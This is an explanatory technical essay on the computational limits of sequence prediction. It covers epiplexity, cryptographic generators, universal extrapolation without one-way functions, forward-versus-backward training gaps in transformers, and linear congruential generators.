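The results so far concern guesses about bits or labels. Finzi and colleagues put the limit in terms of log loss, and they also measure how much of the data's structure a limited observer can use. They start from a description of the data in two parts: a program P that gives a probability to every possible string, and the data themselves, compressed with those probabilities. For strings of n bits, the program must be able to calculate any string's probability, and to generate strings with the right frequencies, within T(n) steps. Among all such programs, P* is the one that minimises

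|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

where |P| is the program's length in bits, X is the random data, usually a whole dataset, and E is the average over X. Two quantities follow:

time-bounded entropy: H_T(X) = E[log₂ 1/P*(X)]

epiplexity: S_T(X) = |P*|

Time-bounded entropy is thus the expected log loss of the best program, and epiplexity is that program's length. A million fair coin tosses have about a million bits of time-bounded entropy and almost no epiplexity, because a tiny program can give every string the same probability. A million tosses of the coin that lands heads three times in four have about 811,000 bits of time-bounded entropy, and their epiplexity is also small because the program only has to specify the probability 3/4. Data have high epiplexity only if they contain many regularities that each save more bits than they take to describe.

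Their Theorem 9 applies these measures to a cryptographic generator G that stretches a random seed of k bits into n bits. If no efficient test has an advantage above ε, then for polynomial time limits

n − 2 − nε < H_T(G) ≤ n + c

S_T(G) ≤ c + nε

where c is a constant that doesn't depend on n. The Shannon entropy of the same output is only k.

The proof turns any program P that compresses the generator's output into a series of tests. For each whole number t from 1 to n, a string passes test t if P gives it a probability of at least 2^−(n−t), which means that P saves at least t bits on it. Since P's probabilities add up to 1, at most 2^(n−t) strings can pass, so a random string passes with a probability of at most 2^−t. The generator's output passes with a probability of at most 2^−t + ε, because otherwise the test's advantage would exceed ε. Adding up these probabilities over t shows that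 P saves less than 1 + nε whole bits on average, and fractions of a bit add at most one more. P's average loss is therefore more than n − 2 − nε bits.

Epiplexity must be small because the uniform program can describe any string in n + c bits total, so the best program and the data compressed with it can't take more than that together. If the compressed data take nearly n bits, the program can take little more than c bits. The tests contain the program P, so the theorem needs a generator that is secure even against attackers given advice in advance.

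Take a seed of k = 128 bits and an output of n = 1,000,000 bits, and suppose that no test within the time limit has an advantage above one in a trillion. Then nε is a millionth of a bit, and the measures come apart:

| Measure | Value for the generator's output |
|---|---|
| Shannon entropy | 128 bits |
| Length of a program that prints one given output | 128 bits plus the generator's code |
| Time-bounded entropy | about 1,000,000 bits |
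| Epiplexity | a small constant |

A predictor with unlimited computation loses 128 bits and then makes no errors. The best efficient predictor loses at least 999,998 bits. About 999,870 of these are divergence, the avoidable part of the loss. This efficient predictor is essentially the program for fair coin tosses, and it contains neither the generator's rule nor the seed.

### Strings that are easy to check but hard to continue

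No efficient program can recognise a cryptographic generator's output without the seed. *Limitations of Autoregressive Models and Their Alternatives* (Lin, Jaech and colleagues, 2021) constructs strings that are easy to recognise but still infeasible to predict. Each consists of a logical formula followed by values that make it true, such as "(A₁ or not A₂ or A₃) and (A₁ or not A₄)" followed by 1101. A program can check a string by substituting the values into the formula. It can then easily calculate the string's weight, which is (1/3)ⁿ⁺¹ for a valid string of n symbols and zero for any other string. Dividing each weight by the sum of all the weights gives the string's probability.

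The difficulty comes right after the formula, when a predictor has to give the probability that the first value is 1. We can turn any formula φ into the new formula "A₁ is false, or φ holds for the other variables". The new formula always has solutions with A₁ = 0, but it has solutions with A₁ = 1 exactly when φ has a solution. So we could use a predictor that detects whether the next symbol can be a 1 to determine whether φ has a solution. Determining this is the satisfiability problem, and an efficient method for it would efficiently solve every problem whose solutions are quick to check.

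Lin and colleagues proved that even approximating the next-symbol probabilities within any constant factor is infeasible. This holds even for a version in which every string is possible, as is normally the case for language models. They assume that no efficient algorithm can solve satisfiability, even with a polynomial amount of advice prepared for each input length. Trained weights are advice of this kind, so more data or longer training cannot remove the limit. *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* (2024) proves a similar result assuming only P ≠ NP. If someone discards all outputs of a model that fail some quick check, there may be no efficient autoregressive model that can produce exactly the remaining strings.

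Models can get around the limit in several ways, each with a drawback. A large enough table can store the answers, but it has to grow faster than any polynomial in the length of the strings. *Autoregressive Modeling with Lookahead Attention* (2023) summarizes the limit as requiring a model to use either that much space or that much time when it makes predictions. A model can also score whole strings instead of individual symbols, but then sampling from it may be infeasible. Alternatively, a model can first write hidden symbols, such as the solution, and then write a formula that fits them. This makes generation easy, but calculating the probability of a given string may be hard.

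These results concern the hardest formulas. Lin and colleagues left open whether most sets of easily checked strings pose the same difficulty. For products of primes, typical cases are hard too. *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025) considers documents like those in Yudkowsky's first example, which give a number and then its prime factors. The paper assumes that, for long enough primes, no efficient algorithm can factor the product of two random ones with probability above 1%. Under this assumption, the output of any efficient next-token model is at a statistical distance of at least 0.99 from the true documents. (Statistical distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event, and is at most 1.) A model that came closer could factor numbers by completing the sentence "The prime factors of m are".

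### Stored seeds and finite lengths

Theorem 9 averages over random seeds. If the sequence is fixed, a program that contains the 128-bit seed can predict all million bits without loss. If the sequence appears many times in the training data, a large enough model could also memorise it without the seed.

A pseudorandom function with one fixed key is an intermediate case. Finzi and colleagues describe a model that stores the key K and gives exactly the right probability to every pair of x and F_K(x). An efficient, perfect predictor therefore exists, and someone who knows the key could build it by hand. The theorem about pseudorandom functions only implies that no efficient learner can find this predictor from the pairs if the key is random.

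The theorems are also asymptotic, so they describe what happens as the seed grows and strictly don't apply to a fixed seed length such as 128 bits. Even trying all 2¹²⁸ seeds counts as constant time, because 128 is a fixed number. For an actual generator, we have to estimate the best advantage an attacker can gain in a given number of steps. Stanford's version of Yao's theorem takes this form, and it divides the test's advantage by the number of bits, m. A test with a 1% advantage on a million bits therefore guarantees only that an efficient predictor can guess some bit with a probability of 0.50000001. This edge lowers log loss on that bit by about 3 × 10⁻¹⁶ bits, which no training run would detect.

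The limits on predicting generators depend on the existence of one-way functions, which no one has proved. Cryptographers can build a generator from any one-way function, and a cryptographic generator is itself one-way, so either both exist or neither does. Even a proof that they exist would not show that a particular design, such as the one in JAX, is secure. Converse theorems describe how much an efficient predictor could achieve if one-way functions don't exist.

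## If one-way functions did not exist, could every generated sequence be predicted?

If one-way functions did not exist, an efficient predictor could get close to the true next-symbol probabilities for most positions in a sequence, without being given the process that generated it. This would work for nearly any process that runs efficiently and draws its secrets at random. The method is a faster variant of Solomonoff induction, a predictor that Ray Solomonoff described in 1964 and that no computer can run.

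### Weighing every program by its length

Solomonoff's predictor treats every computer program as a possible generator. It gives a program of s bits a weight of 2⁻ˢ, which is the chance of producing that program by tossing a coin for each bit. Its probability for a sequence x is

S(x) = Σ 2^(−|p|) · P_p(x)

where the sum runs over all programs p, |p| is the length of p in bits, and P_p(x) is the probability that the output of p begins with x. (The programs can toss coins too. No program may be the beginning of another, which keeps the weights from adding up to more than 1.) To predict the next symbol, the predictor compares S for the possible continuations. Programs that gave the observed symbols a low probability hardly count, and of two programs that fit equally well, the shorter counts more.

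Suppose the true generator is a program of s bits that gives x the probability P(x). It is one of the terms in the sum, so S(x) is at least 2⁻ˢ · P(x), and

log₂ 1/S(x) ≤ log₂ 1/P(x) + s

Solomonoff's predictor therefore has a total loss at most s bits higher than that of a predictor that knows the generator, however long the sequence is. Goldberg and colleagues state the bound as O(s), a constant times s, because the exact figure depends on details such as the programming language.

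For a 1,000-bit generator and a million binary symbols, the excess is at most 0.001 bits per symbol on average. By Pinsker's inequality, the statistical distance between two distributions is at most the square root of half their divergence, so the predicted probability of a 1 is off by at most about 0.02 on average. In general, after about s/(ε²δ) symbols, the predictions are within ε of the true probabilities at all but a fraction δ of the positions.

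The bound also covers cryptographic generators. If a generator's code is 10,000 bits long and it expands a random 128-bit seed into a million bits, Solomonoff's predictor loses at most 10,128 bits on the output, even though it is given neither the code nor the seed.

No computer can calculate S. It would have to know which programs will eventually print another symbol, and no general method can tell a very slow program from one that runs forever. Hirahara and Nanashima write in *Complexity-Theoretic Universal Inductive Inference* that Solomonoff's approach cannot be realized as a finite-step algorithm. Stopping every program after t steps makes the sum computable, but there are still exponentially many programs to try.

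### Sampling a seed that fits

In 1990, Russell Impagliazzo and Leonid Levin suggested that an efficient version would be possible if one-way functions did not exist. They called it universal extrapolation but left out the details. Hirahara and Nanashima (2023) point out this gap and fill it in *Learning in Pessiland via Inductive Inference*.

In the simplest case, the predictor knows the generator's rule but not the seed. Computing the first output symbols from the seed is easy. If one-way functions do not exist, an efficient algorithm can reverse this computation and find a seed that yields the symbols observed so far. The predictor then runs the generator from this seed one step past the observed symbols to predict the next one.

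It matters which of the fitting seeds the algorithm finds. Suppose the generator modulo 16 has printed 0 and then 1. Three of its sixteen seeds fit: 1, 2 and 5. The predictor proceeds as follows:

1. Pick one of the three seeds at random.
2. Run the generator from it. Seeds 1 and 5 print a 1 next, and seed 2 prints a 0.
3. Repeat this many times and count the 1s.

The share of 1s approaches 2/3, the probability an ideal predictor would give. With 900 repetitions, it will usually be within three percentage points of that value. But an algorithm that always returned the smallest fitting seed would pick seed 1 every time. It would predict a 1 with certainty, and its loss would be infinite if the true seed was 2.

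Impagliazzo and Michael Luby had already removed this obstacle in 1989. As Goldberg and colleagues recount, the pair proved that if efficient algorithms can find some input that produces a given output of any easily computed function, then efficient algorithms can also choose nearly uniformly at random among all such inputs. *Non-Trivial Zero-Knowledge Implies One-Way Functions* (2026) states this precisely. Let M be an efficient program that turns random bits r into an output M(r). An extrapolator receives only M(r) and returns r′. It succeeds if the statistical distance between the distributions of (r′, M(r)) and (r, M(r)) is below 1/p, where p is any chosen polynomial. Such extrapolators exist for every M if and only if one-way functions do not, though in this version they only have to work for infinitely many input lengths. Running the generator onward from r′ instead of r cannot increase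 the distance, so the predictions are just as accurate.

The extrapolator does not need to find the true seed. In the example, its predictions are as good as possible even though it picks the true seed only a third of the time.

If the rule is hidden too, the predictor can treat the program as part of the seed. Impagliazzo and Levin used a universal machine, which runs any program it receives. They gave it t random bits and stopped it after t steps. The random bits start with a particular s-bit program with probability 2⁻ˢ, so Solomonoff's argument still works for programs that finish in time. The function from the random bits to the output is easy to compute, so if one-way functions did not exist, the predictor could invert it. It would sample a program that fits the observed symbols, along with that program's coin tosses, and run it further to predict the next symbols.

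We already know an algorithm that would do the inverting. Levin's *Notes for Miscellaneous Lectures* mentions a method for inverting easily computed functions that is at most a constant factor slower than any other method. It runs all programs in parallel, gives shorter ones more time, and checks their answers. The constant can be astronomically large, so the method would be of little practical use even if one-way functions did not exist.

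### Learning in Pessiland

In 1995, Impagliazzo gave the name Pessiland to a world without one-way functions in which some problems are hard to solve even in typical cases, though their solutions are quick to check. People there would have neither fast general problem-solving methods nor secure cryptography. Nobody has proved that we don't live in Pessiland.

Hirahara and Nanashima found a benefit of Pessiland and suggested renaming it "Learnabilica". They consider processes with a hidden state. An efficient procedure draws the initial state at random, and at each step an efficient program produces an output and updates the state. An observer who knows neither the program nor the state watches the outputs, picks a step, and must produce the next output with nearly the same probabilities as someone who knows the initial state would.

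A state of s bits contains only s bits of information. Whenever knowing the state would substantially improve a prediction, the next output reveals part of it, so this can't happen at many steps. For example, five symbols from the generator modulo 16 are enough to determine its seed.

Hirahara and Nanashima proved that an efficient learner for all such processes exists if and only if one-way functions do not. Here, a function counts as one-way if it is hard to invert at infinitely many input lengths, even if not at every large length. With probability 1 − δ, the learner's predictions come within ε of the truth at a step it picks at random from the first O(s/(ε²δ)). A learner that Moni Naor and Guy Rothblum published in 2006 had to know the program and needed about s/(ε⁴δ²) observations. For a 128-bit state and ε = δ = 0.1, ignoring constants, the 2006 learner needs 128 million observations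 and the newer one needs 128,000.

Prediction doesn't require knowledge of the program, which matters for security. A Bloom filter is a compact record of a set that sometimes reports an item as a member when it isn't. Its designer might hide the source code to keep attackers from finding such items, but without one-way functions, this would not help. Hirahara and Nanashima describe a single attack that would then work on every non-trivial filter, in time polynomial in the time it took to generate the code.

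Several other learning tasks are equivalent, including learning to imitate an unknown distribution from samples and agnostic learning, in which the learner competes with the best available rule even if no rule fits the labels perfectly. Without one-way functions, the learner can compete even with rules that no efficient program can compute, provided an efficient process generates the labelled examples. It can sample random bits that would have led the process to produce the given input, and read off the label they also produce.

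In the average case, then, every hidden process can be learned if and only if cryptography is impossible. "Average case" means that an efficient random procedure chose the secrets and the learner may fail on rare ones. Learning a process does not make its coin tosses predictable, even in Pessiland.

Processes that emit quantum states may be harder to predict. *Universal Inductive Inference of Quantum States* (2026) proves that no efficient quantum algorithm can learn all of them, even on average, if one-way puzzles exist. A quantum computer can easily generate such a puzzle together with its solution, but cannot solve it from the puzzle alone. The paper treats their existence as a more general assumption than the existence of one-way functions, so quantum sources might be unpredictable even if one-way functions did not exist.

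### Generators with a specially chosen secret

A program can also contain a fixed string that no efficient random procedure would produce, such as the result of a very long calculation. The absence of one-way functions guarantees inversion only on typical random inputs, which may not be enough to predict such a program's output.

Hirahara and Nanashima measure the difficulty by computational depth. The depth of a string x is roughly minus the logarithm of the probability that a random program prints x within t steps, given that it prints x at all. A deep string has a short description, but reconstructing the string from it takes a long time. The running time of their learner grows exponentially with this depth. The probability that an efficient process produces a string of depth above k is at most about t · 2⁻ᵏ, so it almost never produces very deep strings. But according to Goldberg and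 colleagues, some s-bit programs produce sequences whose depth is proportional to s.

Their survey describes a way around this under a stronger assumption. Write K(x) for the length of the shortest program that prints x, and Kᵗ(x) for the length of the shortest that does so within t steps. Suppose an efficient algorithm, given any n-bit string x, returns a number between K(x) and Kᵗ(x) + O(log n) with probability at least 2/3. Then, by Theorem 5.2, an efficient algorithm can extrapolate the output of every program, including those with specially chosen secrets. The extrapolation algorithm runs in time polynomial in the program's length and running time, among other things. For blocks of n bits, it needs a sequence of about n²s/(ε⁶δ⁵) blocks, up to logarithmic factors. With single bits, a 1,000-bit program and ε = δ = 0.1, that is about 10¹⁴ symbols, compared with a million for Solomonoff's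 predictor.

The algorithm cuts the sequence into large blocks. It gives the earlier blocks to the random programs as free input, called advice, so the programs only have to reproduce the start of the current block. The whole sequence has depth at most about s, spread over many blocks, so most blocks add little depth beyond what was already in the advice. Sampling a program that fits one of these blocks takes polynomial time.

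Estimating program lengths helps with prediction because a cryptographic generator's output has a short, fast program, while a random string almost never does. An algorithm that can tell the two apart breaks the generator, and by Yao's theorem it can be turned into a predictor. In *On One-way Functions and Kolmogorov Complexity* (2020), Yanyi Liu and Rafael Pass proved that one-way functions exist if and only if calculating Kᵗ is mildly hard on average, for suitable polynomial time limits. To prove one direction, they use an algorithm that inverts functions to search, at each possible length, for a program that prints the string within the time limit, and they take the smallest length at which the search succeeds. So for typical strings, measuring Kᵗ, inverting functions and extrapolating sequences are either all feasible or all infeasible, but Theorem 5.2 needs an estimate that works for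 every string.

Goldberg and colleagues rank five learning abilities, which they call "learning paradises", from strongest to weakest. They range from extrapolating the output of every program to predicting the values of a randomly chosen circuit slightly better than chance. Each ability implies the next, and even the weakest would rule out one-way functions, so none of the five is possible if secure cryptography exists. Researchers do not yet know exactly how each ability relates to standard cryptographic assumptions.

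The survey also applies this theory to language models, using the link between next-token prediction and compression. According to the survey, the theory does not contradict the success of machine learning, because the five abilities concern unrestricted circuits or programs, and nobody has shown that current learning algorithms have these abilities or can break standard cryptography.

### Labelling data that nobody can predict

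Even if one-way functions exist, an algorithm can learn to label the output of an unknown process without learning to predict what comes next. *Learning with Simulators* (Voitovych, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) gives such an algorithm. The paper separates the process that generates the data from the rule that labels them. The process produces T items, one at a time. The learner sees each item, guesses whether its label is 0 or 1, and then learns the correct label.

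Suppose a cryptographic generator outputs large numbers, and each number's label is 1 if the number is at least some unknown c. The learner can't predict the numbers, but the labels narrow the range in which c can lie. After a thousand numbers, the next one has only about a 1 in 500 chance of falling within the remaining range, where its label is uncertain.

The theorem requires the process to run within a known polynomial time limit p. The labelling rule must be fixed before the process draws the items, and it must belong to a known class of bounded VC dimension. The VC dimension of a class is the largest number of items that its rules can label in every possible way. The threshold rules in the example have VC dimension 1, because no threshold gives the label 1 to the smaller of two numbers and the label 0 to the larger. The learner also needs a subroutine that takes labelled examples and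 finds a rule in the class that fits them, whenever such a rule exists.

Regret is the number of errors the learner makes beyond those of the best rule in the class. Here the true rule is in the class and makes no errors, so regret simply counts the learner's mistakes. For VC dimension d, the algorithm runs in time polynomial in Tᵈ and p(T), and its expected regret is at most a constant times

d log T + d · 2^(K + 2 log K)

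where K is the length of the shortest program that generates the process within the time limit. The first term grows slowly and the second does not grow with T at all, so the share of wrong labels falls towards zero. A single algorithm achieves this for every process within the time limit.

K matters because it limits how long a process can keep picking numbers in the middle of the remaining gap around c. Each such number could make the learner err, but the process's program would have to contain about one more bit of c for each one, so a short program can produce only a few.

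The algorithm first runs random programs to obtain sample sequences. It lists every way that rules in the class could label the items in those sequences and builds a candidate predictor for each. It then chooses among the candidates at random and lowers the weight of those that make mistakes. Unlike universal extrapolation, it does not need to find programs that fit the sequence observed so far, a task that would be infeasible if one-way functions exist.

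The guarantee is mostly of theoretical interest, because the second term is enormous for realistic programs. With K = 100 and d = 1, it already exceeds 10³⁴ errors. A slower algorithm replaces that term with about dK errors (100 in this example), but its running time is exponential in T. The true rule must also be in the class. Otherwise, no learner that relies on a limited number of such sample sequences can always keep its regret from growing in proportion to T, even with threshold rules.

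The result also doesn't help with labels that come from a pseudorandom function. With a 128-bit key there are 2¹²⁸ possible rules, and their VC dimension can be as high as 128. The running time could then be polynomial in T¹²⁸, which is infeasible. The required subroutine would also have to find a key that fits the examples, which the function is designed to prevent.

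## Does the order of the data decide what a predictor can learn?

An efficient predictor that can compute hashes has a much higher loss when a hash comes before its text than when the text comes first. Transformers show the same kind of asymmetry in experiments, which is large on arithmetic data and small on ordinary English and French.

### Why the total should not depend on the direction

The chain rule of probability splits the probability of a pair in two ways:

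P(x) · P(y | x) = P(x, y) = P(y) · P(x | y)

where P(y | x) is the probability of y once x is known. Taking logarithms turns the products into sums. A predictor that uses the true probabilities therefore has the same total loss whether it reads x or y first. The same holds for sequences of any length, and the direction only changes which symbols the loss falls on.

Papadopoulos, Wenger and Hongler (2024), in *Arrows of Time for Large Language Models*, illustrate this with the 81 lines of the single-digit multiplication table, such as 3 × 4 = 12. In forward order, the 3 and the 4 each carry log₂ 9, or 3.170, bits of information, and the answer adds none because the factors determine it. In reverse order, the final 2 comes first. Twelve of the 81 lines end in 2, so it carries log₂(81/12), or 2.755, bits. Four of those twelve have a 1 before the 2, so the 1 adds 1.585 bits. Only one of those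 four has 4 as its second factor, so the 4 adds 2 bits, and the 3 is then certain. The total is 6.34 bits in both directions.

To predict backwards this well, a model needs the number of lines that end in 2 and the factors that give 12. It can memorise these for 81 lines, but for products of long primes it would have to factor each product.

### Two primes and their product

Papadopoulos and colleagues tested this on lines such as 0019 × 0023 ↔ 73400000. Each line gives two primes, smaller first, and then their product (here 437) with its digits reversed. The primes in the experiment had up to five digits. The researchers trained two identical transformers, each with about 405 million parameters, one to predict the lines from left to right and the other from right to left. The right-to-left model sees the product first and must then predict the factors, as in Yudkowsky's list.

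The 9,592 primes below 100,000 form about 46 million pairs, so an ideal predictor has a loss of 25.5 bits per line in either direction. The table compares this with the measured losses, converted to bits from nats (units based on natural logarithms, each worth 1.443 bits).

| Predictor | Smaller prime | Larger prime | Product | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal, forwards | 13.0 | 12.5 | 0 | 25.5 |
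| Trained model, forwards | 13.0 | 12.5 | 6.6 | 32.0 |
| Ideal, backwards | 0 | 0 | 25.5 | 25.5 |
| Trained model, backwards | 0.0 | 12.1 | 31.1 | 43.3 |

The forward model predicted the primes as well as possible but had not fully learned to multiply, which added 6.6 bits to its loss. The backward model lost about 18 bits more than the ideal. It divided well, predicting the smaller prime with almost no loss once it had the larger one. But it lost 12.1 bits on the larger prime, where a predictor that ignored the product would have lost 13.0, so using the product reduced its loss by only 0.8 bits.

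Those 0.8 bits probably come from the size of the product rather than from factoring. A product close to ten billion must have two factors close to 100,000, while a smaller product leaves more possibilities. If the primes were spread evenly, the product's size alone would give about 0.83 bits of information about them. By the same rough calculation, a predictor that used only the distribution of product sizes and the fact that nearly all products end in 1, 3, 7 or 9 would have a loss of about 31.3 bits on the product, compared with 31.1 for the backward model.

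Papadopoulos and colleagues attribute much of the gap to the difficulty of factoring, and argue that no model of reasonable size could close it, because a model that did would be an efficient factoring algorithm. This is a good argument for primes with hundreds of digits, but the primes here have at most five. A program can find the smaller factor by trying at most 9,592 primes, which takes a fraction of a millisecond. One forward pass of this network uses roughly 800 million operations, or more than 80,000 for each candidate, so weights that factor these numbers may well exist. The training set also contained 100 million lines drawn from only 46 million pairs, and the model did not memorise the factors despite this repetition. The experiment therefore shows that training failed to find a way to recover the factors, but it is little evidence of what an efficient predictor could do.

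### A theorem for one-way permutations

Finzi and colleagues proved that a gap must exist for every efficient predictor if the data come from a one-way permutation. This is a one-way function f from n-bit strings to n-bit strings that gives each string exactly one preimage. Let X be a random n-bit string and Y = f(X). Theorem 13 states that, for every constant c and all large enough n,

H(Y) + H(X | Y) > H(X) + H(Y | X) + c log₂ n

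Here H is the time-bounded entropy for polynomial time, and H(X | Y) is the corresponding loss on X after the predictor has read Y.

Three of the four terms are easy to work out. X is uniformly random, and so is Y, because f only rearranges the strings. The terms for X and Y are therefore n bits each, up to a constant. The term for predicting Y from X is at most a constant, because the predictor can compute f.

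For the remaining term, let φ(y) be the probability that the best efficient predictor gives to the true preimage of y. Its average loss on X is the average of log₂ 1/φ(Y). By Jensen's inequality, this is at least log₂ 1/p, where p is the average of φ(Y). Anyone can attack f by drawing one string at random according to the predictor's probabilities. This attack finds the preimage with probability p. Since f is one-way, p eventually falls below 1/nᶜ, so the average loss on X exceeds c log₂ n bits.

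For example, if no efficient attack succeeds more than once in a million attempts, the loss is at least 19.9 bits. If the best efficient attack succeeds with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰, the loss is at least 100 bits. The theorem guarantees only c log₂ n because the definition of a one-way function rules out only success rates of at least one over a polynomial in n.

As a corollary, an efficient model that gives probabilities in both orders and predicts the forward direction almost perfectly must violate Bayes' theorem, because the two orders give some pairs different probabilities. For some x, the forward probability of the pair (x, f(x)) exceeds the backward one by a factor that grows faster than any polynomial in n.

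### Rule 30 forwards and backwards

Typical one-way functions are too complicated for a small transformer to learn even in the easy direction. Finzi and colleagues therefore used Rule 30, a cellular automaton. It updates a row of cells, each 0 or 1, and the new value of a cell depends only on its old value and those of its two neighbours:

| Left, centre, right | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
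|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New centre | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The bottom row, 00011110, is 30 in binary. Under this rule, the new cell copies its left neighbour if the centre and right cells are both 0, and otherwise takes the opposite value.

The eight cells 0 1 1 0 1 0 0 1 form a ring, so the left neighbour of the first cell is the last cell. The first cell is 0 and both its neighbours are 1. The pattern is 101, so the new cell is 0. The second cell has the pattern 011 and becomes 1. Continuing round the ring gives 0 1 0 0 1 1 1 1.

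The researchers applied eight such steps to random rows of various lengths and trained transformers to predict the two rows in either order. With the starting row first, the models reached the lowest possible loss. With the final row first, their loss stayed above it. (In a separate experiment, the researchers hid some of the starting cells.)

With more steps, even the forward direction became too hard, and models of up to nine layers made no progress on 48 steps with 64 cells. An ordinary program needs only 3,072 cell updates, but each step depends on the one before, and nine layers are few for computing 48 steps in sequence.

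Eight steps of Rule 30 cannot be one-way in the cryptographic sense, although Finzi and colleagues, citing Stephen Wolfram's work on cellular automata, write that the rule is believed to be one-way. Suppose we want the row that came before 0 1 0 0 1 1 1 1, and guess that its last two cells were 0 and 1. The rule then determines the cell to their left, then the next one, and so on round the ring until we return to the two guessed cells and can check them. This guess works, and the other three lead to contradictions. Since there are only four possible guesses, any row has at most four predecessors, and at most 4⁸, or 65,536, rows lie eight steps back, however long the row is. A program can check them all in moments. Rule 30 could be one-way only if the number of steps grows with the length of the row, or if the observer sees only some of the cells.

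Theorem 13 doesn't cover Rule 30 either, because Rule 30 is not a permutation. It maps both a ring of all 0s and a ring of all 1s to all 0s. So the gap in this experiment, like the gap on the primes, is a fact about these networks and their training.

### Reading English and French backwards

In 1951, Claude Shannon had people guess the letters of English text forwards and backwards. Guessing backwards felt much harder to them, but their scores were only slightly worse.

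Papadopoulos and colleagues repeated the comparison with transformers. They trained models with 405 million parameters on about 27 billion tokens of web text per language. The models could use up to 256 tokens of context. In English, the final loss was 2.88 nats per token forwards and 2.902 backwards, a difference of 0.76%. In French, it was 2.788 and 2.862, a difference of 2.65%. These gaps are about 0.03 and 0.11 bits per token.

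The gap widened as the researchers lengthened the context from 16 to 512 tokens and as they used larger models. In French it rose from 0.15% at 5 million parameters to 2.65% at 405 million. In English the smallest model did 0.33% better backwards, and the forward advantage appeared only in larger models. Text in nine other languages, including Turkish, Vietnamese and Hebrew, was also easier to predict forwards. The gap remained when the researchers rebuilt the tokens from reversed text, so tokenization did not cause it.

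Predicting French text backwards doesn't require inverting a one-way function, so Papadopoulos and colleagues looked for a milder explanation. They considered rules in which each output bit is the XOR of some input bits, which is 1 when an odd number of them are 1. A rule is sparse if each output depends on few inputs. For example, let y₁ = x₁ and let every later yᵢ be the XOR of xᵢ and xᵢ₋₁. With eight bits, adding up the number of inputs each output depends on gives 15. In the inverse rule, each xᵢ is the XOR of y₁ to yᵢ, so the total is 36, and x₈ depends on all eight bits of y. The inverse of a random sparse rule is also usually less sparse than the rule.

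In their experiments, transformers learned sparser rules more easily. The researchers also trained forward and backward models on a sparse rule until both had mastered it, then changed the rule slightly and trained them for 400 more steps. After six changes, the forward model's loss was 0.367 and the backward model's was 0.387. After two changes, the difference was within the measurement error. A program can invert any of these rules quickly, so the forward and backward models differ in how easily they learn, not in what an efficient predictor could compute.

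They suggest that language favours the forward direction because people can teach each other only those changes to a language that are simple when read forwards. Over time this would make languages simpler in that direction. The explanation is plausible, but they tested it only on artificial bit strings, and it doesn't explain why the gap is three times as large in French as in English.

### Does the training objective have a direction?

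*Reversal Invariance* (Sahasrabudhe, 2025) argues that next-token training does not distinguish between text and its reversal. Its Theorem 4.5 states that for every model and body of text, a relabelled version of the model has the same loss on the reversed text. A corollary predicts that a model trained on a text and one trained on its reversal will have indistinguishable learning curves.

But the proof reverses both the text and the causal mask, the part of a transformer that stops each position from using later ones. With both reversed, the model predicts each token from the same tokens as before. If a line has 8,051 before its factors, the model still predicts the factors from the product. Papadopoulos and colleagues reversed only the text, so their backward models had to predict each token from the ones that originally came after it. The theorem doesn't cover that comparison, and the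 gaps they measured contradict the corollary.

The broader claim does not conflict with their results. By the chain rule, log loss has no preferred direction, and Sahasrabudhe accepts that an apparent preference for one direction can come from the data. The measured gaps come from the data combined with the limits of the networks and their training. Sahasrabudhe ran no experiments, but cites reports that models trained on reversed text do as well as others. A difference of less than 1% in English could easily be mistaken for equality, and small models may show no difference at all.

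Sahasrabudhe also argues that this kind of training overlooks the asymmetry of language, which the paper measures by the divergence between the probabilities of text and of reversed text. That doesn't follow, because ordinary training can teach a predictor the direction of a sequence even when neither direction has a lower loss. For example, the sequence 0, 1, 2, 0, 1, 2 and so on is as easy to predict backwards as forwards, but a predictor that has learned that 1 always follows 0 gives the reversed sequence a probability of zero.

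### Chess games with the final board first

A model can have a higher loss without having learned less. Finzi and colleagues trained transformers with 1 to 160 million parameters on chess games from Lichess, in two formats. One gave the moves and then the final board position, which a program can work out by playing through the moves. The other gave the final position first, so the model had to predict the moves that led to it.

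They estimated epiplexity from the training runs, because nobody can search all programs for the best one. They trained a student network on text generated by a teacher network and added up the divergence between the two at each step. The sum is roughly the number of bits needed to encode what the student learned.

With the board first, the models predicted the games less well (higher loss) but learned more structure from them (higher epiplexity). When the models had little compute, the difference disappeared, probably because they learned only surface statistics that both formats share.

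A model does not always learn more from the harder order. When a hash comes before its text, the model has almost nothing to learn. But a final chess position contains many partial clues, which a model can use without reconstructing the whole game. For example, a missing bishop means that an earlier move captured it.

The researchers then trained 10-million-parameter models of both kinds on two new tasks, with 50,000 examples of each. The first task was to find the best moves in difficult chess puzzles, and the two formats led to about the same accuracy. The second was to sort positions into nine classes by which side was ahead and by how much, as judged by the program Stockfish. The models that had seen the board first were clearly more accurate on this task.

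Finzi and colleagues suggest that predicting moves from a final position forces a model to represent the board in more depth. But part of the advantage may come from the format, because each example in the second task begins with a board, as did the games the better models trained on. The puzzles begin with moves, which should have favoured the other models, but those models did no better on them. Format alone is therefore a less likely explanation, although two tasks and one size of model are not much evidence. Finzi and colleagues also caution that high epiplexity does not guarantee better results on any particular task, because the structure a model has learned may be irrelevant to it.

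## Can transformers predict weak pseudorandom generators?

Transformers can learn to predict several weak generators, even with seeds and settings that never occurred in training. They can do this because a weak generator's output contains regularities that an efficient predictor can use. Theory rules out such prediction for cryptographic generators. For the simplest weak generators, researchers have also worked out much of the method the network uses.

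### Five steps of a linear congruential generator

The generator modulo 16 is a linear congruential generator, or LCG. An LCG calculates each number from the one before:

xₜ₊₁ = (a · xₜ + c) mod m

Here "mod m" means the remainder after division by m. The number a is the multiplier, c the increment and m the modulus. In the example, a = 5, c = 3 and m = 16. These are the first five steps from the seed 2:

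| Step | Calculation | Number | In binary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | seed | 2 | 0010 |
| 1 | 5 × 2 + 3 = 13 | 13 | 1101 |
| 2 | 5 × 13 + 3 = 68 = 4 × 16 + 4 | 4 | 0100 |
| 3 | 5 × 4 + 3 = 23 = 1 × 16 + 7 | 7 | 0111 |
| 4 | 5 × 7 + 3 = 38 = 2 × 16 + 6 | 6 | 0110 |
| 5 | 5 × 6 + 3 = 33 = 2 × 16 + 1 | 1 | 0001 |

The last binary digit alternates between 0 and 1. The last two digits cycle through 10, 01, 00 and 11. The last three repeat every eight steps, and only the leading digit takes all sixteen steps to repeat.

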